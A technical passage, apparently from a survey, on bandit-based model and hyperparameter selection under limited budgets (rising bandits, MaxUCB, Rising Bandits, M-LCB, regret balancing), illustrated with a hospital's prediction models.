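The proven margins are far too wide to use. For two candidates, 1,000 quanta, ρ = ½ and an upper limit of 1 on α, the margin after an equal split of the whole budget is about 58, although no loss in this setting can exceed 2. With these margins, neither stopping condition could be met, so REST-SURE would explore until the budget ran out. To stop exploring earlier, the user has to shrink the margins and give up the guarantee.

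REST-SURE's regret bound for two candidates matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors and an extra term of order 1/√T. For ρ = ½, an equal split that picks the right candidate also has regret of order 1/√T, so the theorem doesn't show that REST-SURE does better. The user must also know ρ in advance, and Cella and colleagues report no experiments. The most useful part of REST-SURE is its stopping conditions, which can be applied to any reasonable forecast.

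### Rising bandits with a fixed budget

Mussi and colleagues drop the fixed formula for the curves. As in DAUB, they assume only that expected rewards never fall and that each increase is no larger than the last, but their theory, unlike DAUB's, allows for noise. To get explicit rates, they also assume that the increase from pull n to pull n + 1 is at most c × n^(−p) for some p above 1. The curves of Cella and colleagues satisfy this with p = 1 + ρ.

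The two algorithms use only an arm's most recent results. After n pulls of an arm, this window contains its last h = εn results, with ε set to a quarter in the experiments.

R-SR is a version of successive rejects that uses the average over this window instead of the full average. The window average is a cautious estimate of final performance because it doesn't include any further growth.

R-UCBE is an index rule. It compares the latest window with the one before it, extends the growth between them in a straight line to pull T, and adds an exploration bonus of

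σ(T − n + h − 1)√(a/h³)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and a is set by the user. The bonus is large because extending a line magnifies noise. Suppose σ is 0.04, T is 1,000 and an arm has had 100 pulls, so that h is 25. The window average has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but the projected growth has one of about 41 points.

For R-UCBE, the probability of choosing the wrong arm is at most 2TK × exp(−a/10), as long as a is below a limit that depends on the unknown gaps. UCB-E has the same difficulty. R-SR doesn't need a, and its error probability is at most

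(K(K − 1)/2) × exp(−ε(T − K)/(8σ² L H₂))

This bound has the same form as the one for successive rejects, but the constants differ and H₂ now uses the gaps after T pulls. Mussi and colleagues prove a lower bound with a similar exponent, so R-SR is optimal in the worst case up to constants.

The R-SR bound holds only if the budget is large enough. At the end of each stage, the best arm's current rate of growth, extended over T pulls, must be at most half the gap to the arms that matter at that stage. For B and C, with a window of a quarter, this condition requires a budget of about 18,500 quanta, although C is the better choice from 400 quanta onwards. Without noise, R-SR would choose C at 1,000 quanta, but by a margin of only 0.1 points.

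Some minimum budget is unavoidable, even without noise. On some problems with many arms, no algorithm does better than a random guess unless T is at least

Σ (1/(8Δ_i))^(1/(p − 1))

summed over the inferior arms. The proof uses arms that all rise and then level off, except that one of them might keep rising. The algorithm has to pull each arm until the point where it would level off. For p = 1.5 and gaps of 2 points, this is about 39 pulls for each inferior arm, or 3,900 for a hundred of them.

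In simulations with five arms and very little noise (σ = 0.01), the best arm changed at a budget of 185. R-UCBE chose correctly soon after, while R-SR needed about 1,000 rounds to bring its error rate below 5%. R-SR still had lower simple regret, because R-UCBE had used so many pulls on other arms that the best arm was poorly trained. R-SR is therefore the better choice for a user who must keep the model as it stands, though one who can retrain the winner from scratch might prefer R-UCBE.

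R-SR is also more robust to noise than R-UCBE. R-UCBE started to get worse at σ = 0.05, and at σ = 0.5 it was wrong 80% of the time at every budget, the same as picking one of the five arms at random. R-SR reached low error rates at all but the highest noise level.

On the film reviews, the rules chose the right model for the following numbers of budgets:

| Rule | Basis for judging a model | Correct out of 11 |
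|---|---|---|
| R-UCBE | Recent average plus projected growth | 9 |
| REST-SURE | Fitted curve | 6 |
| R-SR | Recent average | 5 |
| Equal split | Recent average | 4 |
| Successive rejects | Average of all results | 3 |
| Equal split | Average of all results | 2 |
| UCB-E | Average of all results | 2 |

This was a single run per budget on one dataset, so a difference of one or two budgets means little. The contrast between UCB-E and R-UCBE is more convincing. REST-SURE relies on a fitted formula, which can be wrong in a way that more data doesn't correct. It chose correctly at only two of the six largest budgets (5,000 and up), and in a separate test with arms whose growth changed abruptly, its errors persisted even at large budgets.

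*Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* cites problems with K arms on which, even with diminishing returns, a deterministic algorithm can fall short of the best arm's reward by a factor proportional to K, and a randomised one by a factor proportional to √K. The guarantees improve if the curves level off more sharply. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) adds that, on real learning curves, the algorithm's best setting varies between problems, and proposes learning it from earlier problems.

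### How real learning curves behave

Without diminishing returns, reliable selection can be impossible. Mussi and colleagues compare an arm whose expected reward is always 0.75 with one whose expected reward is 0.5 until the last pull, when it either jumps to 1 or stays at 0.5. Whatever the budget, every algorithm has an error probability of at least 22% in one of these two cases.

Real curves are rarely that extreme, but many do break the assumption. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured learning curves on 265 tabular datasets, starting with 16 training examples and increasing the number by about 9% at each step. They repeated each measurement 25 times with different data splits and counted only statistically significant violations.

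On the 72 most carefully chosen datasets, without feature rescaling, the error rate rose at some point as the data increased in 11.1% of curves, and 10.3% of curves violated diminishing returns. At least one of these behaviors appeared in 14.3% of curves. The significance test could produce up to 5% false alarms, but it was also strict enough to miss real violations.

A few learners account for most of the problem. These are the shares of badly behaved curves over all 265 datasets:

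| Learner | Original features | Standardised features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Random forest | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Neural network | 27.9% | 16.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% | 42.6% |

The hospital group can therefore be fairly confident about its forest, and about its linear model if that is a logistic regression. It should standardise the features for its network, rescaling each one to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

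The harm depends on the kind of violation. About 7% of the curves on the 72 datasets showed "dipping", where the error rises and doesn't recover. DAUB's upper bound still holds for these curves because the learner ends up worse than the line suggests, so the main harm is wasted training. About 4% showed "peaking", where the error rises for a while and then falls again. A selector that measures the slope near the peak detects no improvement and may suspend or drop a learner that is about to recover. Sudden improvements after a flat stretch, which Yan and colleagues found in some neural networks, create the same risk.

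Some peaks are easy to avoid. Linear discriminant analysis peaks when the number of examples roughly equals the number of features, so with forty features, a first sample of several thousand examples is already past the peak. Many of the network's peaks occurred because the software processes examples in small batches and sometimes left only one or a few for the last batch. Sample sizes that are multiples of the batch size should prevent this.

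Forecasts from a fitted formula are also less accurate for badly behaved curves. When Yan and colleagues fitted power laws to the curves, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for the badly behaved ones as for the others.

Two well-behaved curves can also cross, as those of B and C do. Yan and colleagues ran successive halving on five learners whose curves rarely cross and on five whose curves often do. In the first group, it nearly always chose the best learner or the runner-up. In the second, when the first cut came at 16 examples, it missed both about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for picking a learner at random. Starting at 59 examples narrowed the difference between the groups. The decisive crossings apparently came very early, so they may be less of a problem when the first quantum covers thousands of records. However, LADTree's lead on HIGGS lasted until 5,000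 records.

### Signs of failure in a run

Several signs suggest that the forecasts are unreliable:

- A candidate's projected bound rises after more training. With diminishing returns and no noise, f(n) + (N − n)f′(n) can only fall or stay the same, so a rise larger than the noise can explain means that the curve has become steeper.
- A candidate's held-out error rises by more than its margin when its sample grows. Repeating the run on a different sample of the same size shows whether the rise was bad luck.
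- Most of the projections are above 100% accuracy. The lines are then too noisy or too steep to rank anything, and the training accuracies are making the decisions.
- The forecasts miss. After each increase in sample size, the user can compare the new result with what the earlier points predicted. REST-SURE's formula in particular should be checked this way, with more than one value of ρ.
- The order of the leading candidates changed at the last sample size at which the selector compared them. It may well change again.
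- The selector suspended a complex candidate after a flat stretch at a small sample size.

In the last two cases, the user can train the suspended candidate once on a much larger sample. For the hospital group's network, a run on 500,000 records takes 50 of the 1,000 minutes. If the result is close to the forecast, the group can leave the network suspended. If it is much better, the earlier slopes were misleading, and the network should go back into the comparison while there is still time to train it.

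## Candidates that also need tuning

Most model classes have hyperparameters, settings that the user fixes before training, such as the number of trees in a forest or the learning rate of a network. A poor setting can make a good class look bad, so the hospital group has to try several settings for each class. Each pull now means training and testing a class with a new setting. Since the group will keep only the best model it finds, a class that usually gives mediocre models can still be the right choice if it occasionally gives an excellent one.

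### One problem or two

Researchers call this task the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter problem, or CASH. There are K classes, and class i has its own set of possible settings, Λ_i. If L(i, λ) is the validation loss of class i trained with setting λ, the task is to find the pair

(i*, λ*) = the i and λ in Λ_i that make L(i, λ) smallest

One approach is to treat the choice of class as a hyperparameter and search the joint space. Auto-WEKA and Auto-sklearn, two systems for automated machine learning, do this with Bayesian optimisation. The optimiser fits a statistical model that predicts the score from the settings, tries promising settings, and updates the model with the result. The joint space can be large. Auto-sklearn's has 78 hyperparameters for 16 classifiers, and most of the hyperparameters apply to only one class.

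The alternative is to split the problem into two levels. At the upper level, a bandit method picks a class. At the lower level, a separate optimiser for that class proposes the next hyperparameter setting, and the resulting score goes back to both levels. Each optimiser then has only a few hyperparameters to tune.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose the accuracy of class A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.80 and 0.90, depending on the setting, and that of class B anywhere between 0.67 and 0.93. A has a mean of 0.85 and a maximum of 0.90, while B has a mean of 0.80 and a maximum of 0.93. With random settings, the expected best accuracy is:

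| Settings tried | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.883 | 0.887 |
| 20 | 0.895 | 0.918 |
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.927 |

B is the better class for anyone who can try at least five settings. UCB1 and other rules that maximise the average reward would eventually give nearly every pull to A, which can never exceed 0.90.

The max K-armed bandit, which Cicirello and Smith introduced in 2005, takes the maximum reward as its objective instead of the average. Regret is the expected best reward from giving all T pulls to the best single arm, minus the expected best reward the policy finds. Early methods assumed rewards with no upper limit. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2014) defines the best arm as the one with the heaviest tail, meaning the one most likely to produce extreme values. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so that definition doesn't suit tuning.

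### The objection of Nishihara and colleagues

*No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits* (Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2015) shows that little of the ordinary bandit theory still holds when the goal is to find the lowest single loss. There may be no single arm that is best to pull every time. Suppose one model class always has a loss of 0.5, and another has a loss of 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. With two pulls, the expected lowest loss is 0.5 if both go to the first class, 0.5625 if both go to the second, and 0.375 if each class gets one.

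Nishihara and colleagues also argue that regret measured as a difference is too lenient when rewards are bounded. Any policy that keeps pulling every arm eventually gets close to the upper limit, so its regret goes to zero. In the example above, splitting the 200 pulls equally between the two arms instead of giving them all to B lowers the expected best accuracy by only 0.0013. They therefore measure regret as a ratio. If a policy needs T′ pulls to match the expected loss that the best single arm reaches after T pulls, its regret is T′/T. A good policy should bring this ratio close to 1 as T grows.

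Their main theorem rules that out. For every policy, there are K arms on which the ratio keeps returning to about K or more, however large the budget. As with ordinary bandits, splitting the pulls equally never needs more than K times as many, so no policy does better in the worst case.

The proof constructs a series of ever lower losses and assigns each one to an arm at random. Earlier results don't reveal which arm has the next one, so the policy has to search all K. But these losses quickly become extremely rare. With two arms, the first three turn up with probabilities of 1 in 16, 1 in 65,536 and about 1 in 2 × 10⁴³. The theorem matters for tuning only if good settings are sometimes that hard to find.

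### What tuning results look like

*Put CASH on Bandits* (Rezaei Balef, Vernade and Eggensperger, 2025) examined the rewards from repeated tuning runs, mostly of 200 settings per class, on four benchmarks. The rewards were bounded, with a different limit for each class, and left-skewed, with most settings scoring close to their class's limit and a minority scoring much lower. The distributions changed little during most runs but shifted clearly on one benchmark, YaHPOGym.

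Two constants, L and U, describe how each class's rewards are distributed near the highest reward it can reach, b. The probability that a random setting scores within ε of b lies between Lε and Uε, so a high L means that near-optimal settings are common. For a uniform distribution, both constants equal 1 divided by the distribution's width, giving 10 for class A and 3.8 for class B. With rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the measured L was mostly above 1 and U mostly below 10. Heavy-tailed distributions of the kind assumed in earlier work have an L near 0.

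### The MaxUCB index

MaxUCB, the method that Rezaei Balef and colleagues built on these findings, tries each class once and then always picks the class with the highest value of

best reward so far + (α log t / n)²

where t is the round, n is the number of settings tried in this class, and α controls exploration. They recommend α = 0.5 for rewards between 0 and 1.

This bonus shrinks much faster than UCB1's. At t = 100, it is 0.21 after 5 pulls and 0.013 after 20, compared with 1.36 and 0.68 for UCB1. A smaller bonus is enough because the best of n rewards converges faster than their average. For a uniform distribution, the best of n draws is on average width/(n + 1) below the upper limit, a gap that shrinks like 1/n, whereas the error of an average shrinks like 1/√n.

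The square comes from balancing two possible mistakes. C is the bonus, and Δ is the gap between the best class's expected best reward after T pulls and that of an inferior class.

- **The best class looks too weak.** All n of its rewards are more than C + Δ below its limit. The probability of this is at most e^(−nL(C + Δ)), and since C + Δ is at least 2√(CΔ), also at most e^(−2nL√(CΔ)).
- **The inferior class looks too strong.** At least one of its n rewards is within C of its limit. The probability of this is at most nUC.

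If C = (α log t / n)², the first probability is at most t^(−2Lα√Δ) for any n, and the second is at most α²U(log t)²/n, which falls as n grows. With UCB1's bonus, the second bound would grow like √n and soon exceed 1.

Adding these probabilities over all rounds gives the theorem on wasted pulls. With p = 2Lα√Δ, and p below 1, the expected number of pulls of an inferior class is at most

T^(1 − p)/(1 − p) + 2α√(UT) log T

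Here L belongs to the best class and U to the inferior one. The bound grows more slowly than T, so the share of wasted pulls goes to zero, but it is very loose at realistic budgets. For classes A and B with 200 pulls, the bound on A's pulls is about 255, while a noise-free calculation gives about 15. Rezaei Balef and colleagues likewise counted far fewer pulls in their experiments than the theoretical limit. The proof also assumes that rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which isn't true of an optimiser that learns from earlier settings.

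### Does this answer the objection?

Rezaei Balef and colleagues reply that the theorem of Nishihara and colleagues depends on arms with extremely small values of L, which they did not find in tuning data. They add that regret measured as a difference is meaningful when the classes have different limits, because a policy that settles on the wrong class then keeps getting worse results than it would with the best class.

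The point about L is convincing, but the defence of the difference measure is weaker. An equal split doesn't settle on any class, yet under the same assumptions its regret is at most K/(LT), because the best class gets T/K pulls and the gap between its best reward and the limit shrinks like 1/n. MaxUCB's regret bound is of order K log T/√T, which is larger for big budgets, and it requires setting α from quantities the user doesn't know. So the regret bound gives no reason to prefer MaxUCB to an equal split.

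The theorem on wasted pulls is a better answer. If the share of wasted pulls goes to zero, MaxUCB should need hardly more pulls than the best single class to reach the same result, so the ratio of the two, T′/T, approaches 1. An equal split across K classes can still need about K times as many pulls as the best class.

### MaxUCB on four benchmarks

The benchmarks all used data in table form, with four to seven model classes and 200 or 250 settings per run. Three of them allowed a comparison with joint search, which was random on TabRepo and used the Bayesian optimiser SMAC on TabRepoRaw and YaHPOGym. The table gives the number of datasets on which each bandit method finished ahead of joint search:

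| Method | TabRepo (200 datasets) | TabRepoRaw (30) | YaHPOGym (103) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxUCB | 186 | 24 | 64 |
| Quantile Bayes UCB | 179 | 23 | 65 |
| Rising Bandits | 185 | 16 | 68 |
| QoMax-SDA | 172 | 9 | 59 |
| Ordinary UCB | 135 | 9 | 62 |
| Max-Median | 126 | 6 | 52 |

Splitting the problem into two levels is not enough by itself to beat joint search. On TabRepoRaw, ordinary UCB, which uses average rewards, lost to joint search on 21 of 30 datasets. QoMax-SDA and Max-Median, two general methods for max K-armed bandits, did no better. Only MaxUCB and Quantile Bayes UCB, which ranks classes by a high quantile of their rewards, were significantly better than joint search on all three benchmarks.

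MaxUCB's lead was largest early on. After 50 settings, it was ahead of SMAC on 29 of 30 datasets in TabRepoRaw and 102 of 103 in YaHPOGym. After 100, it was ahead on 21 and 63. Part of the early lead on TabRepoRaw comes from the set-up, in which joint search used its first 50 settings to sample the space before using predictions to guide the search.

MaxUCB's results also depend on α. With α = 0, which means no exploration, it beat joint search on only 6 of the 30 TabRepoRaw datasets. On YaHPOGym, α = 0.8 had 75 wins, compared with 64 for the default of 0.5. Rezaei Balef and colleagues chose 0.5 because it worked well across these same benchmarks. They ran the competing methods with their usual settings, so the comparison probably favours MaxUCB a little.

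### Rising Bandits

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Automatic CASH via Rising Bandits*, start from a different description of tuning. (This is Yang Li, not the Lisha Li of Hyperband.) They treat the best accuracy found so far as a curve that rises with the number of settings tried. They assume that the curve is concave, meaning that it has the diminishing returns that DAUB assumes for sample size, and they use the same straight-line forecast. If r(n) is the best accuracy after n settings and ω is the latest growth per setting, the final accuracy lies between

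r(n) and r(n) + ω × (settings left in the budget)

with 1 as the upper limit. The method tries one setting for every remaining class in turn. It drops a class when the upper bound for that class is no higher than another class's lower bound.

Suppose 160 settings remain and the leader has reached 0.900. A class at 0.880 that gains 0.0001 per setting could reach only 0.896, so the method drops it. If the class gained 0.0003 per setting, it could reach 0.928, and the method would keep it.

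Under the concavity assumption, the method never drops the best class, so that class gets at least the T/K settings it would get under an equal split. But the evidence for concavity comes largely from curves averaged over many runs. In a single run, the best accuracy rises in steps, with long flat stretches between them. To smooth the steps, Li and colleagues average the growth over the last seven settings, but that may not be enough. If the settings are random, there is a 65% chance that the best of the first 20 is among the first 13. In that case, the estimated growth after 20 settings is zero, and the method drops the class if any other is ahead, even by luck.

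Nevertheless, the method did well in the experiments of Li and colleagues. They used Auto-sklearn's 16 classifiers and 500 settings per run. On one dataset, PC4, they varied the number of classes from 1 to 16. Rising Bandits reached a validation accuracy of about 95.0% every time. An equal split and joint search matched it when there was only one class, but fell behind when there were more. The table shows by how many percentage points:

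| Classes | Equal split | Joint search (SMAC) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 1.11 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.63 | 1.39 |

Given 16 classes, Rising Bandits dropped 13 in the first fifth of the budget and spent about half the budget on AdaBoost, the best class. On ten datasets, it needed on average 12.6 times fewer settings than SMAC to reach the same validation accuracy. The gain in final accuracy was much smaller, with test accuracy differing by less than one percentage point on 26 of 30 datasets.

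Rezaei Balef and colleagues got a less favourable result on TabRepoRaw, where Rising Bandits beat joint search on only 16 of 30 datasets. The method has to try seven settings in each class before it can drop any, which with seven classes used about a quarter of the budget of 200 settings. On YaHPOGym, where the best class sometimes changed during tuning, Rising Bandits had a lower average loss than MaxUCB. Ignoring the first few results from each class improved MaxUCB's performance on the datasets with the largest shifts, but worsened its early performance on all datasets.

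### Newer methods

Rezaei Balef and Eggensperger (2025), in *In-Context Decision Making for Optimizing Complex AutoML Pipelines*, replace the bonus formula with a prediction. Their method, PS-PFN, uses a neural network trained on artificial tuning runs. The network uses the results so far to predict a probability distribution for the best reward each class will eventually reach. PS-PFN then draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the class with the highest value.

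They compared it with MaxUCB on three benchmarks, including a new one, Complex, which mixes tuning with other kinds of adaptation such as fine-tuning pretrained models. The table gives the average normalised loss, where lower is better:

| Benchmark | PS-PFN, a third of the budget | MaxUCB, a third of the budget | PS-PFN, full budget | MaxUCB, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 0.364 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.298 |
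| TabRepoRaw | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.326 | 0.273 |
| YaHPOGym | 0.149 | 0.172 | 0.126 | 0.120 |

PS-PFN is therefore the better choice for short runs, while MaxUCB has the lower average loss by the end. Even at the full budget, PS-PFN won on 68 of 100 YaHPOGym datasets, so its higher average loss there must come from large losses on a few datasets. Rising Bandits had a loss of 0.139 on that benchmark, worse than MaxUCB, whereas the earlier paper ranked it ahead of MaxUCB. Their ranking there seems to depend on details of the experiment.

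*Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) changes both how a class is chosen and how its settings are tuned. The method arranges the classes and their settings in a tree and picks a class by its best score so far, its average rate of improvement over all the settings tried and an exploration bonus. Either a Bayesian optimiser or a language model then proposes the next setting, with the optimiser taking more of the turns as its predictions improve. On 104 datasets with 300 settings each, the method had an average validation rank of 2.16 among nine methods. Rising Bandits came second with 3.49, ahead of joint search with SMAC. Of the settings the new method tried, 43% were from the best class, compared with 14–28% for the other methods. Xu and colleagues did not include MaxUCB, so it is unclear how much of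 the gain comes from the language model and how much from a better rule for choosing classes.

Language models can also suggest settings without any search. In *LLMs as In-Context Meta-Learners for Model and Hyperparameter Selection*, Attia El Hili, Thomas and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a short summary of each dataset and asked for ten combinations of model class and settings. They found the suggestions competitive on 22 Kaggle competitions, though the training data may have included discussions of those competitions. Such suggestions could give a bandit method a good starting point in each class.

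### Time per setting and lucky scores

MaxUCB's budget is a number of settings, but the hospital group's is in minutes. On a sample of 100,000 records, one setting takes 2 minutes for the linear model, 8.3 for the forest and 10 for the network. If the group uses half of its 1,000 minutes for tuning, it can try 250 settings of the linear model or 50 of the network. Li and colleagues account for this by extending each class's line only over the number of settings that would fit in the remaining time. With a two-hour limit, this version had higher test accuracy than three existing systems, including Auto-sklearn, on 11 of 12 datasets. In the experiments with PS-PFN, a similar correction allowed 3–17% more pulls but didn't always improve the result, because the faster classes were sometimes worse.

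The best validation score is also partly luck, and luck tends to inflate it more when more settings of a class have been tried. With 10,000 validation records and a true error rate of 9%, the standard error is 0.29 percentage points. If 100 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would look about 0.7 points better than it is. Testing all settings on the same patients reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the new method's average rank worsened from 2.16 on validation data to 3.05 on test data. The group should therefore measure the final model's error on records not used in tuning.

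### When to search the joint space

Joint search is better when there are only two or three classes with few hyperparameters each, because the space is small enough for one optimiser. On PC4 with two classes, it finished only 0.22 points behind Rising Bandits, and it needs no rule for dividing the budget. It also makes sense when the classes share hyperparameters that behave alike, such as the learning rate in two kinds of boosted trees, because a joint model can apply what it learns about one class to the other instead of learning it twice.

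A large budget weakens the case for splitting the problem because it gives joint search time to catch up. After trying 200 settings, joint search beat MaxUCB on 39 of the 103 YaHPOGym datasets. The TabRepoRaw results show that joint search is also safer than a bandit method that ranks classes by average reward.

MaxUCB is the better default when there are many classes and at most a few hundred settings. A two-level method is also the only one of the two options that works when the candidates need different kinds of adaptation, such as tuning for one and fine-tuning for another, because they then share no search space.

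## Using one model while the others are still training

So far, the hospital group has finished training its models before using the one it selected. If it needs predictions from the first day, a poor model affects patients during training, so cumulative regret matters again. Suppose the group has K candidate models and can update M of them after each patient. For each patient, it must choose which model to use and which M models to update.

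Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues (2026), in *UCB-Type Algorithm for Budget-Constrained Expert Learning*, propose a method for this setting called M-LCB, which they first posted in 2025. A round has three steps:

1. The method picks M candidates to train and one of those M to serve the prediction.
2. The served model makes its prediction, and the outcome becomes known.
3. The method records the loss of each of the M candidates on that patient and then updates them.

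The hospital group would learn each outcome, and therefore each loss, a month late. The method also assumes that predictions don't influence outcomes, which is false if nurses call the patients the model flags.

### Different bounds for training and serving

The decision about training depends on how good a candidate could become, so it calls for optimism. The decision about serving affects the current patient, so it calls for a model that is reliably good already. M-LCB trains the M candidates with the lowest lower bounds and, among these, serves the one with the lowest upper bound. For a candidate with n updates and average loss L̄, the bounds are

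lower bound = L̄ − U(n)/n − G(n)

upper bound = L̄ + H(n)

L̄ counts each record's loss before the model trains on it, so it measures performance on new data. H(n) is the allowance for chance, √(2 ln(7Kn²/δ)/n), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. G(n) is slightly larger than H(n).

U(n) is an upper bound on how much the candidate's total loss over its first n updates exceeds that of the best function in its class on the same records. The user must know this bound in advance. For gradient descent on a convex loss, U(n) grows like √n, so U(n)/n shrinks like 1/√n and plays the same role as the complexity penalty in Algorithm 3.

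Suppose three candidates have had 10,000 updates each, and δ is 5%:

| Candidate | Lowest risk | Average loss so far | U(n)/n | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all features | 14% | 15% | 1 point | 6.8% | 22.0% |
| Linear, few features | 16.5% | 17% | 1 point | 8.8% | 24.0% |
| Neural network | 9% | 18% | 10 points | 0.8% | 25.0% |

With M = 2, the method trains the network and the larger linear model, and it serves the linear model's predictions. If it used lower bounds to choose both which models to train and which one to serve, patients would get the network's predictions while the network's average loss was still 18%. If it used upper bounds for both choices, the network would get no updates.

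The upper bound also protects patients from a model that does well early by luck. A candidate with an average loss of 10% after only 100 updates would have an upper bound of 65%.

### Smoothing the served model

Guarantees for gradient descent usually cover the average performance of all of a model's versions during training, and the latest version may be unusually bad. M-LCB therefore uses the average prediction of all the candidate's past versions, or a past version drawn at random if the loss isn't convex. The expected risk is then no higher than the average risk of those versions, as with the averaged model of Agarwal and colleagues.

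Smoothing is safe but can be wasteful for a model that has improved a lot. For class C after 100 quanta, it would guarantee only the average loss of 29.9%, while the current loss is 23.0%. Averaged predictions may do better than this guarantee.

### The regret bound

Regret here is the total loss of the served predictions minus what the best function in the best class would have lost. It therefore includes the losses from serving a model that isn't fully trained. If every candidate's envelope grows like n^α, M-LCB's regret after T rounds is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, of order

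√(KT/M) + (K/M)^(1 − α) T^α

The first term comes from finding the best candidate, and the second from training it.

The proof compares the served model with the best candidate in each round, assuming that all the bounds hold:

- If the best candidate is among the M in training, the served model's upper bound is no higher than the best candidate's. The excess loss is therefore at most the distance between the best candidate's two bounds.
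- If it is not, all M candidates in training have lower bounds below the best candidate's lowest risk. The served model's upper bound is at most the average upper bound of the M, so the excess loss is at most the average distance between their bounds.

Every update narrows the gap between a candidate's bounds, and summing these gaps gives the result. The argument works because the served model is always one of those in training. With M = 1, the method must therefore serve the model it trains, which in the example is the network.

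For K = 10 and α = ½, the two terms are equal and the bound is 2√(10T/M), which is 6.3√T for M = 1 and 2.8√T for M = 5. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound on total extra loss is 632 for M = 1 and 283 for M = 5, an average of 0.063 and 0.028 per round. (With δ = 5%, the omitted logarithm would multiply the first term by about 3.8.) Extra updates help less when the candidates learn more slowly. With α = ¾, raising M from 1 to 5 lowers the bound over 10,000 rounds from about 2,090 to 1,330.

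Latypov and colleagues prove that, for α of at least ½, no method can beat this rate on every problem by more than logarithmic factors. But if the group could serve any candidate, simply updating them all in rotation and serving the one with the lowest upper bound would give a regret bound of the same order, because each would have about MT/K updates by the end. Unlike rotation, M-LCB can concentrate updates on good candidates when the gaps are large, and it guarantees, at the same rate, that the M classes it trains are on average nearly as good as the M best.

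A single slow learner can dominate the bound. If U(n) is β_k√n for candidate k, the second term becomes √T times

β_best + √(Σβ_k²/M)

When M = 1 and ten candidates each have β = 1, this factor is 4.2. Raising one inferior candidate's β to 10 increases the factor to 11.4.

### If the envelope is wrong

If the user sets the network's U(n)/n to 1 point instead of 10, the network's lower bound rises from 0.8% to 9.8%. That is the highest of the three, so the network gets no update. The linear models' lower bounds rise as they train, so the network would eventually get another update. But that update depends on the wide allowance for chance. If the user cut the allowance to 3% of its proven size, the network's lower bound would be 16.8%. Neither linear model's bound is likely to rise that high, so the network might never train again.

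An envelope that is too large wastes updates instead. The candidate keeps a low lower bound, so it occupies one of the M places long after its performance has levelled off. With M = 1, patients also get its predictions during that time. The user has to guess the envelope for neural networks because their loss isn't convex. When M is 2 or more, it is safer to guess somewhat too large.

### Tests of M-LCB

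The first test used ten generalised linear models, each of which passes a weighted sum of the features through its own fixed curve. One of the ten generated the labels, and two others had almost the same curve where most of the data lay. Latypov and colleagues averaged 30 runs for M = 1, 2 and 3. M-LCB found the right model, and its regret was competitive with that of two earlier methods. M-LCB gave most of its updates to the best models, while LimitedAdvice, an earlier method that can also update several candidates per round, spread them more evenly.

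This test used only 3% of the allowance for chance that the proof requires, so the proven guarantee doesn't cover it. The 3% figure was chosen on a separate problem with six models, where values between 0.3% and 100% gave similar results.

In the second test, the models predicted which of three dose levels of the blood thinner warfarin each patient needed. The test used seven candidate models and resampled 5,528 patients to make 20,000 rounds. With M = 2, M-LCB had a total loss of 6,604, compared with 6,589 for the best single candidate. However, each patient appeared about 3.6 times on average, so the rounds often repeated patients the models had already trained on.

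The third test had no repeats and used 2,126 recordings of fetal heart rate and contractions, with 15 candidates and three possible diagnoses. With M = 4, M-LCB was right 95.0% of the time and made 105.6 errors on average, 23% more than the best single candidate's 86.0. In the warfarin test, the extra loss was only 0.2%. A short run leaves less time to make up for losses from exploration. M-LCB still chose better sets of models to train than rotation, LimitedAdvice and a third method.

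### Agents that learn by acting

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. When a selector chooses among several agents, only the one in control gains experience, and without a simulator there is no way to know what the others would have earned. The selector therefore trains and uses one agent per round.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan (2020), in *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection*, choose agents so that their estimated regrets stay equal. Let N_i be the number of rounds agent i has had, R_i its total reward, and U(n) a known limit on the best agent's regret after n rounds. The selector first computes an optimistic estimate of the best possible reward per round:

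b = the highest value of (R_i + U(N_i))/N_i

It then estimates each agent's regret as N_i b − R_i and picks the agent with the lowest estimate. An agent can have low regret because it acts well or because it has been picked few times, so the rule both exploits and explores.

Suppose U(n) = √n. Agent A has earned 80 in 100 rounds, and agent B has earned 15 in 25. The optimistic values are 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, so b is 0.9. The estimated regrets are 10 for A and 7.5 for B, so B gets the next round. If B keeps earning 0.6 per round, it gets about nine rounds before A's turn comes.

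If the limit U holds, b is at least the true best reward. The chosen agent's regret is then at most U, because its estimated regret is no higher than that of the agent that set b, which is exactly U. The total regret over K agents is therefore at most K times the largest value of U. In River Swim, a small test environment, the method adapted to the best of three agents.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that, on some problems, every near-optimal selector must at least roughly balance the agents' regrets. A selector that neglects an agent could stop running it one round before it would have started acting perfectly.

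### When nobody knows the best agent's regret

An agent's regret can't be calculated from its rewards alone, because it also depends on the best possible reward. Suppose two agents earn 0.9 and 0.8 per round. If the best possible reward is 0.9, only the second agent has any regret. If it is 1.0, both do, and the second has twice as much as the first. The selector should allocate its budget differently in these two cases, but it sees the same rewards in both. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to prove that a selector that doesn't know the best agent's regret can't always match that agent. If the regret bound U is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is too large, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

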